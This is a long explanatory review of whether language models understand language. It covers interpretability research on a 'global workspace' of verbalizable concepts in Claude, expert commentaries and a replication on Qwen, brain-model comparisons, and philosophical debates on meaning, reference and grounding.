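Researchers can also compare a model with a theory of how the brain works, without using brain recordings, as Whittington and colleagues did with the hippocampus. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. It reports that a small part of Claude's activations holds concepts that Claude can name, reason with and apply to many tasks, and it compares this part to the "global workspace" that one theory attributes to the brain. The finding mainly concerns flexible use, one of the abilities that brain scores reveal least about. Gurnee and colleagues work for Anthropic, and outsiders have no access to Claude's activations, so independent researchers can repeat the experiments only on other models.

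### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel and largely in isolation. One process might recognise faces while another keeps the body upright. People are unaware of most of this activity. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processes. Someone who notices that a pan is hot can then say so, reach for a cloth and remember to warn the children. Because the broadcast reaches the processes that produce speech, people can usually report what is in the workspace.

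Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to turn this into a theory about neurons. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the workspace as a network of neurons with long connections, densest in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and the higher temporal areas. When a stimulus reaches awareness, activity in this network rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and then sustains itself. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness sometimes causes ignition and sometimes fades, and intermediate responses are rare. The workspace can process only one thing at a time, so people concentrating on a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Not all neuroscientists accept this theory, and other theories explain conscious access differently.

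### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues started from the idea that people can report what is in the workspace. They looked for directions in Claude's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either next or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to a vector in layer l affects the vectors after the last layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

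Here h(l, t) is the vector at position t after layer l, and h(final, t′) is the vector after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that gives how fast each number in the final vector changes with each number in the earlier one. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 texts.

Averaging across texts separates directions that generally make a word more likely from those whose effect depends on the context. Suppose a small step in direction A raises the score for "dog" by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in three texts, while a step in direction B changes it by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. B has the largest single effect, but its average is zero. A's average is 0.2, so the lens links "dog" with A.

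To read a vector from a middle layer, the researchers multiply it by J(l) and then apply the model's last step:

p(token) = softmax[O norm(J(l) h(l))]

O is the model's final matrix, and norm rescales the vector as the model normally does. The result ranks every token by how strongly the vector inclines the model to say it. The logit lens is the same calculation without J(l). It is less reliable in earlier layers, where the model represents concepts in different directions.

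Each token has one direction per layer. The "J-space" is the set of vectors made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Each direction can involve every unit in the layer, so the J-space isn't a separate group of units. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. It holds meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Before that, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token.

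The researchers can also swap one concept for another. If an activation has a value of 3 along the "spider" direction and 0 along "ant", the swap exchanges the two values and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Naming a concept and keeping it in mind

To test whether these concepts are reportable, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". This result is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions that affect what Claude says.

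For a stricter test, the researchers derived a vector for each concept from Claude's activations when asked about it, without using the lens. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the remainder scaled to the same size. Most of what Claude represents about a concept therefore has little direct effect on naming it. But the split uses the lens, so the remainder excludes directions that promote the relevant words. Tasks in which Claude never says the concept provide better evidence that the J-space does more than choose words.

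One such task tested deliberate control. Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through, "orange" was the top word in several layers. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" in later layers. Over many trials, the target concept rarely appeared without an instruction. It appeared often when Claude was told to think about it, and less often when Claude was told to ignore it.

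The fruit example is weak evidence of control, because mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The sum is better evidence, since the instruction mentions neither nine nor seven. Another experiment changed only the question before a text. When asked for the next word, Claude gave an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position. When Claude was asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. Claude used the grammatical information both times, but it was in the J-space only when Claude was asked about it.

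### Steps that Claude doesn't write down

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the concept "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the new concept's answer became the most likely one after a swap in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

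The "spider" direction might contain some information about the number eight, in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting any reasoning. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude uses the concept before computing the answer.

The researchers also derived vectors for the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. The J-space part of these vectors, which accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, was enough to change the answer in 61% of 90 questions. The rest of each vector changed the answer in 28% of the questions, but in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space content at its original values. So most of the effect of the non-J-space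 part came from its influence on the J-space in later layers.

The results of each step in longer calculations also appeared in the expected order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In a rhyming couplet, the planned rhyme "fight" appeared at the start of the line it would end. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan also influenced the word before the rhyme.

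The unspoken concept can be in a different language from the answer. When Claude had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the lens alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" made Claude answer with the Chinese word for "long". Wu and colleagues had used English words to make Chinese text more positive or negative, and this replacement changed a more specific part of word meaning.

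### One concept for many questions

If many processes can use a concept in the J-space, the same swap of that concept for another should change Claude's answers to different questions about the same thing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which summarizes the study, gives an example with four prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. When "France" was replaced with "China" in the J-space in the same way for each prompt, Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap should have changed at most one of the answers.

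The swap worked less reliably across the full experiment than in this example. Gurnee and colleagues tested four questions for each of four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Claude may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match any single token. The results for countries are therefore good evidence that Claude uses a shared concept for many purposes, but the experiment doesn't show how many other concepts work this way.

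The researchers also looked for signs of broadcasting in Claude's weights. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random directions. The researchers also found attention heads that preferentially copy J-space content from one token to later ones. To test these heads, they added a concept's direction to the activations while Claude read a question about whether someone had implanted a thought. Claude named the concept in 54% of trials with the heads intact, but in only 9% with the top 1% of these heads removed. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

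### Tasks that continue without the J-space

Global workspace theory also predicts that well-practised processes can run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with tasks that use the same information in different ways. In one set, they replaced "Spanish" with "French". In another, they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties while Claude processed fixed-width lines of text.

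| Material | Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish passage | Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Spanish passage | Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Spanish passage | Continue the text | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Spanish passage with a French sentence added | Say whether the language changes | Yes | Yes |
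| Lines of text | Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Lines of text | Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Lines of text | Continue with suitable line breaks | Break at about the right width | No change |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the language tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. Claude may not need the label to continue the text, because attention can still use the Spanish words. The line breaks show more directly that Claude can use information from outside the J-space. No numbers appeared in the lens while Claude continued the text, yet it broke the lines at about the right point, so it must have represented their length elsewhere.

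To see what Claude can do with much less in its J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that were already among Claude's ten most likely next tokens. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

With J-space content removed, Claude could still judge sentiment and grammatical acceptability, find the odd one out, answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and locate answers in a passage. Its performance on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, a simple cipher and the TriviaQA quiz fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its steps, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text. Claude remained fluent throughout,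 and most of the damage was to tasks closer to functional competence. Removing J-space content therefore has nearly the opposite effect of removing language-selective units.

The distinction between automatic and flexible tasks doesn't fully explain these results. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, yet Claude did worse on TriviaQA, which largely tests recall. The tasks Claude could still do well mostly require choosing an option or copying a phrase, while those it did worse on require it to produce its own words. Since the J-space directions promote words, removing them could make it harder for Claude to find the right word as well as to reason. Keeping the directions for the likely next tokens would not protect the words Claude needs later in the answer. The swaps are better evidence that the J-space is involved in reasoning, because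 they change an answer to a specific alternative instead of just making it worse.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a task will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. But then the claim that automatic tasks run without the J-space would be true by definition, and the experiments could no longer test it.

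### Where Dehaene and Naccache accept the parallel

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. They agree that the J-space, like the brain's workspace, holds a small selection of reportable information and connects widely to the rest of the system. They also accept that the same content can serve many computations and that routine processing can proceed without it. They find it especially interesting that training produced this organisation without anyone designing it.

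Two experiments that followed from their exchanges with Anthropic support the comparison with deliberate control. In one, Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants and the Louvre but not France, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. After "France" was removed from the earlier part of the J-space's range of layers, Claude could still name the country almost as well, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Removing "France" from the later part made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction. The early representation seems to help Claude hold back an obvious answer, as the prefrontal cortex does in people.

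The other experiment adapted a test of whether people and animals can connect two events across a gap in time. The first word of each sequence determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space content made Claude worse at completing the sequence when other words separated the pair, but not when the two words were adjacent.

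### What they find missing or unproven

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the study had not shown ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a rapid transition to an all-or-none representation, but still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated. They propose showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to check whether J-space content switches on suddenly while activity in earlier layers rises steadily.

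Dehaene and Naccache also thought the J-space's capacity was too large. About 25 of its directions are active at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But several directions can belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole 80-word list appeared after the first few items, including words Claude had not yet read. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals had largely disappeared after one colour. The J-space seems to represent a current topic more than a list of separate items. Dehaene and Naccache consider this closer to a single "state of mind", but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

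Dehaene and Naccache's theory predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. They consider this difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace. They give more weight to recurrence, since loops between brain areas can sustain a thought without new input, while a transformer computes only in response to its input. They allow that successive layers could partly replace these loops, and that a model also feeds its own output back to itself as it writes. But a model can reason silently only for a fixed number of layers, and must write down intermediate results to continue for longer.

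Claude also has no lasting episodic memory, since conversations don't change its weights, and no body with a location and signals of pleasure and pain. The lack of a body matters to semantic understanding mainly because of grounding, which none of the J-space experiments test.

Dehaene and Naccache know the theory better than almost anyone, but they helped create it and have an interest in finding that it applies more widely. They also wrote the commentary over several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, while the study was still changing.

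### A set of concepts or a single workspace

Anthropic published this commentary with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one of the others, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it is used. They find signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, which would also require specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found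 such modules.

Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on later output. This selection alone could explain why the directions are unusually influential, even if each works in a different way. The attention heads that copy J-space content suggest a shared mechanism, but the measurements are averages, so each head might copy only part of that content.

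The method also limits what the study can show about meaning. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without their relations. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show how Claude connects them. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the true workspace might represent a dog differently as an agent than as a patient, a distinction the lens would miss. The study therefore provides much more evidence about using a concept flexibly than about combining concepts into the meaning of a sentence.

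These results do not settle whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Dehaene and Naccache expect that explaining how a system processes conscious information will leave nothing about experience unexplained. Butlin and colleagues regard the results as the most significant evidence of consciousness from research on language models' internal mechanisms, but they remain very uncertain, partly because consciousness may require a living body. Removing J-space content made Claude describe its own experiences in flatter, more mechanical language. It had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences, so the result is little evidence about whether Claude has experiences.

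### Replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, wrote the third commentary. After receiving an advance draft from Anthropic, he and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from only 25 short texts.

Nanda says they replicated the core claims in Qwen, but the results were mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructing it to think about a concept worked moderately well. The tests with several languages and with typing errors worked. Qwen's layers fell into less distinct bands than Claude's. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

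The two-step questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", so changing "France" would also change "Paris" without any intermediate step. He thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude, because in Claude swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace.

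The replication also found that Qwen's single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens after ambiguous text such as puns, lines of poetry and crossword clues. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised such text less often. For example, Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but with steering it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. The researchers chose this example by hand, tested only two prompts for each kind of ambiguity, and couldn't rule out that steering had disrupted the model in some other way. If the result holds up, the lens can reveal that a model is working out how to interpret a sentence, as well as which concepts it is using.

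Anthropic has released code for the method and a demonstration on open models. Nanda found that the lens takes little compute to build. His team also built one for a much larger Qwen model in about an hour, using four texts. It seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it closely.

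## From likeness to understanding: the arguments

Brain scores, localizers and probes all measure something narrower than understanding. To conclude from any of them that a model understands language, one needs an argument roughly like this:

1. People understand language because of what their brains do.
2. A particular structure in the brain explains part of this ability.
3. A language model has the same structure.
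4. Therefore the model has the part of understanding that the structure explains.

The "structure" could be an arrangement of word meanings, a semantic hub, a record of who did what to whom, or a global workspace. Hardly anyone disputes that brains produce understanding. It is harder to show that a particular structure explains it, because the activity seen in a brain scan can accompany understanding without producing it. The language network, for instance, responds as strongly to well-formed nonsense as to sensible sentences.

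The word "structure" also tends to change meaning partway through the argument. The structure that explains understanding in a brain has to be a mechanism, a set of parts that work together to produce it. An encoding model detects information that a language model shares with the brain. If "structure" means a mechanism in step 2 and information in step 3, the conclusion doesn't follow even if both steps are true.

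The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a structure contributes the same thing wherever it occurs. A spark plug helps an engine run, but it does nothing on a workbench. The brain's proposed semantic hub connects areas for sight, sound and touch, and nobody knows how much of that contribution a similar hub could make in a model that has only text.

### Searle's water pipes

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that even a perfect copy of the brain's pattern of activity wouldn't understand anything. In his Chinese room example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Searle considered the objection that a program could simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. In his reply, the man operates a system of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse. The rule book tells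 him which valves to open for each question, and after all the right "firings" an answer in Chinese comes out.

Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the order in which neurons fire but lacks their causal powers to produce understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet.

Many critics of Searle's Chinese room argument answer that the man in the room is only a component. Single neurons don't understand Chinese either, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. Searle replied that the man could memorise the whole system, run it in his head and still not understand a word. But this assumes that any understanding the process produced would belong to the man, which is what the critics deny.

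Zenon Pylyshyn put the objection differently in a commentary published with Searle's article. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by the words. Searle accepted that this could happen, but Pylyshyn found it hard to believe, as do most people who think mental abilities depend on organisation.

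If Searle is right, no discovery about a model's organisation could count in favour of its understanding, because he already grants that the pipes match the brain's organisation perfectly and still denies that they understand. His view would gain support if some biological property of neurons, apart from the signals they pass on, turned out to affect understanding. For example, patients with partial implants might report that words had lost their meaning even though the implants passed on all the right signals. If the patients noticed no change, that would count against him, though he could question their reports.

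However, rejecting Searle's conclusion isn't enough to support the argument from likeness. His critics attribute understanding to a system that reproduces every neuron firing in a brain. A transformer doesn't do this, and its patterns of activity correlate only modestly with the brain's.

### From a good prediction to a shared mechanism

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out the reasoning behind many model-brain comparisons in formal logic. In simplified form, it says that if a model works as the brain does, its activations will predict brain activity, and since they do predict it, the model works as the brain does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a model that works differently from the brain could also predict its activity. A sundial, for example, predicts the hands of a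 watch well on a sunny day, though the two share no mechanism.

The criticism is correct about proof, but most scientific evidence has this form and can still be strong. Its strength depends on how likely the same result would be without a shared mechanism:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the mechanism is shared) / P(result if it is not)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model and the brain share a mechanism. If a high brain score is 90% likely with a shared mechanism and 60% likely without one, a high score raises that chance only to 27%. If a high score were 10% likely without a shared mechanism, it would raise the chance to 69%.

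Brain scores are usually closer to the weaker case. When features with no linguistic content can match GPT-2 XL under shuffled splits, a high score is nearly as likely without a shared mechanism as with one. Better controls make such a coincidental match less likely, and interventions can reduce the likelihood further. If disrupting the same operation in a model and in a brain caused the same unusual pattern of errors, the match would be difficult to explain unless the two had something in common. That result would answer Guest and Martin's objection for that operation, but finding more very different systems that score equally well would strengthen the objection.

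### Matching one region but not its relations to others

Vision research provides many such examples. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second video clips. Models with quite different designs and training matched the same regions about equally well. In almost every region, the best models predicted brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

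The researchers then asked more of the models. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some regions closely and others less so. V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, detects simple features such as edges, so it should match V1 in another person better than it matches regions that handle more complex features. Höfling and colleagues therefore used one person's activity in a region to compute a score for every region in another person. They call this list of scores an alignment pattern. They computed the same kind of list for a model layer and correlated the two. Here is an example with invented numbers and only three target regions:

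| | Score for V1 | Score for V4 | Score for MST | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two models equally as models of V1. But model B matches MST, a region that responds to motion, even better than it matches V1, so it probably contains a broad mixture of visual information rather than anything specific to V1.

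The patterns were very consistent from person to person, and all 47 models fell short of that consistency. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn from video, had the highest ordinary scores overall but low pattern similarity for most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a high score may be enough for a tool that predicts brain activity, but not for a model of how the brain computes.

The new test also has limits. A correlation between patterns ignores their overall level, so a model that matched every region poorly could still pass this part of the test. The researchers guard against this by also requiring a high ordinary score. They also compared the patterns with the physical connections between regions and found above-chance agreement in only six regions.

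The study doesn't include language models, but the problem probably extends to them. Their activations predict responses to stories across much of the cortex, including regions with very different functions. A comparable test would take the layer that best matches the language network and check whether it matches the theory-of-mind and multiple demand networks only as well as another person's language network does. If language models passed, step 3 of the argument from likeness would be better supported. If they matched all three networks equally well, their high scores would look more like model B's.

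### Understanding without a brain-like structure

A failure to match the brain wouldn't show that a model lacks understanding either. Many philosophers hold that mental states are multiply realizable, meaning physically different systems can have the same mental state or ability. Hilary Putnam argued for this in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). Mammals and octopuses have very different nervous systems, but both presumably feel pain and hunger. Putnam thought it unlikely that pain is the same physical state in both. He proposed that a state counts as pain because of its role, such as being caused by injury and leading the animal to avoid the cause.

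William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999) that such examples describe mental states in less detail than brain states. If "hunger" covers whatever makes an octopus or a person look for food, we should describe their brains just as broadly, and then they may turn out to have more in common. Comparisons between language models and people face the same problem. "Predicts the next word from context" describes both GPT-2 and, on some theories, a human listener, while "has attention heads" describes only GPT-2. Whether the two realize understanding differently therefore depends partly on which description we choose.

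Even if many mechanisms could produce understanding, few may work well in practice. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are of doing it, which they call the contravariance principle. If they are right, systems that become very good at language should become more alike. But Höfling and colleagues cite evidence that vision models have recently kept improving without becoming more brain-like. They suggest that models and brains first converge on the general statistics of natural scenes and may then solve harder tasks in different ways. This could also explain why the Pythia models' reasoning improved during training after their brain alignment had levelled off.

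Multiple realizability would gain support if two systems had the same range of abilities and made errors in the same places, but carried out different steps. The taxi model that finds routes across Manhattan without anything like grid cells is a small example, though navigation is much simpler than understanding a story. The idea would lose support if models with different designs and training data all developed the same intermediate steps as the brain. So far, researchers have mostly compared models with similar designs and training text, so agreement among them doesn't show there is only one solution.

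### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Whether any structure is enough for understanding depends on what meaning is. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to convey. On this definition, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn this relation, because intents don't appear in its data.

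Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything the messages describe. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but if the other islander asks how to build a catapult from coconuts, Bender and Koller expect it to fail because it has no idea what a coconut or a catapult is.

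This has done poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore consider a stronger octopus whose answers never reveal it as an impostor. Many people still feel that its messages mean nothing to it, but its behaviour no longer supports that view, so the case for it now rests on a theory of meaning.

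Findings can still be relevant under the definition that Bender and Koller use. Most text has an author with something to convey, and inferring what the author means might help a model predict the text. The claim that form reveals nothing about intent would be hard to defend if researchers found representations of an author's intent that held across different wordings, and if changing those representations changed the model's interpretation. The claim would be stronger if text-only models kept failing wherever answers depended on experience that people rarely put into words. These models match human ratings of taste and movement less well, which is some evidence for that. The argument is also weaker against models that learn from pictures and sound, since it concerns training on form alone.

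### Meaning as relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning requires a link to things in the world. They favour conceptual role theory, in which a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Someone who knows that a postage stamp is something you buy, stick on an envelope and use to pay for delivery knows most of what "postage stamp" means. Words such as "unicorn" have a meaning even though they refer to nothing.

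If Piantadosi and Hill are right, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell whether it has meanings. They can't tell from its design, training data or objective. This makes brain comparisons, especially those using RSA, more relevant than they are on any other theory here, because RSA compares two systems by the relations among their items.

Relations among words partly reflect relations in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 a few colour terms with their RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to use. GPT-3 then gave good codes for colours it hadn't been shown. It could also learn directions such as "left" or "north" from a few small grids of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grids. Smaller models could not generalise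 in this way. A few examples were enough to connect the words to a new domain, presumably because GPT-3 already represented how those words relate to one another.

But the need for examples points to the main weakness of the theory. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. A model trained on the altered texts would learn the same relations as before, with the two labels exchanged. Nothing in the relations would determine which word was about which side. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, so something outside the network must explain why ours fits our world. A defender of the theory could answer that this problem concerns reference, and that the model has every other part of the meaning.

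Piantadosi and Hill's position would gain support if a model's concepts were related to each other in the same way as people's across many tasks, and if changing one relation changed the inferences that depend on it. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude produced a result of this kind. In GPT-3, however, the distances between concepts changed with the task. If that persisted in newer models, it would suggest that they give human-like answers without having stable conceptual roles.

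### Reference through a community of speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that reference matters but deny that a speaker needs direct contact with the thing referred to. They rely on externalism, a tradition in philosophy. Putnam, one of its founders, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community in which other people could tell the difference. Most of us similarly talk about quarks or ancient Babylon without having encountered either.

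What a word refers to therefore depends on its history as well as on what is in the speaker's head. An ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell "elm" refers to nothing, because nothing connects the trail to the way people have used the word. Language models, by contrast, learned "elm" from texts by people who used it to talk about elms, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for a model's word to refer to elms too.

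The same reasoning applies to the octopus. It learned "coconut" from messages from people who had handled coconuts, so its use of the word may be part of the same history.

Joining a community of speakers may require intentions. Putnam, for example, intended to use "elm" as other English speakers do. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that meaning requires intentions, because most expressions can mean several things and only the speaker's intention determines which one is meant. On this view, if models have no intentions, their words have no meaning of their own, whatever the history of those words.

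Hardly any brain-scanner result matters to this dispute, because two systems with identical activations could have learned their words in different ways, but evidence about intentions would matter. Claude's planned rhymes show that a model can represent a word in advance and steer towards it, but not that it intends to convey something by that word. An internal state would be better evidence if it fixed which kind of bank a model was talking about before the model chose its words, and made the model correct listeners who thought it meant the other kind. If researchers looked carefully for such states and found only word-by-word associations, that would favour the view that a model's outputs have meaning only for its readers.

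### Whether training can ground a vector

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether anything inside a model is about the world, regardless of how people interpret its words. They adapt the question from Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more symbols. Transformers process vectors instead of symbols, but vectors related only to other vectors seem no more connected to the world than the symbols in Harnad's dictionary.

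They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about |
| Sensorimotor | a concept and representations of sight, sound or movement |
| Relational | a word and other words |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations of the same exchange |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of facts |

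Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. Other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations, including the sensorimotor grounding that people often find missing in language models. To show this, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. But it would still learn from a dataset, without direct contact with the world, so in this respect it would differ from a language model only in how much information its data contain.

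In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, even if through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. A neuron that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake when it fires without an edge, because detecting edges is its function. The two conditions partly overlap with those Harding proposed for calling a pattern of activity a representation.

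Text meets the first condition indirectly, because the people who write it perceive and act in the world. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. When developers train a chatbot to answer accurately, success depends on facts about the world as well as on which words usually follow which. Internal states that carry the relevant information then persist because they help. More tentatively, they think text prediction alone may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where tracking the board helps a network predict legal moves. They conclude that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for grounding. They add that grounding doesn't amount to understanding.

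Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from fine-tuning has a gap, because human raters often decide which answers count as accurate. Training might then select internal states that track what raters believe instead of what is true. Researchers could test this with questions that most raters get wrong. If a state tracked the truth on those questions, and had become stronger during fine-tuning because it improved accuracy, that would support the argument. If it tracked the raters' beliefs, it would still be about something, but not about the subject of the question, such as uranium or elections.

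Two commenters on the post object to the whole approach. One argues that a thermometer also correlates with temperature but understands nothing, and that a more complicated chain of causes makes no difference in principle. The other points out that engineers also select an industrial controller's settings because those settings guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both examples, since they claim only that a state has content, not that the system has a mind. But this makes grounding fairly easy to achieve. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

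*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. In one sense they clearly could. If chance produced a model with exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one, it would give the same answers and have the same brain score, but its states would have no history of selection and so, on this account, no content. The history explains how a model came to have useful states, but the states explain what it does now. Because both models would have the same brain score, similarity to brain activity can't establish grounding. At most, it suggests which states carry information worth investigating.

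### Passing content beyond the language network

Casto and colleagues approach the question from neuroscience and leave reference aside. They hypothesize that deep understanding begins only when the language network exports content to other brain systems.

This proposal limits what the argument from likeness can show. If the language network provides only shallow understanding, even a model that matched it perfectly would have shown only shallow understanding. Evidence of deeper understanding would have to come from other systems and from how content reaches them.

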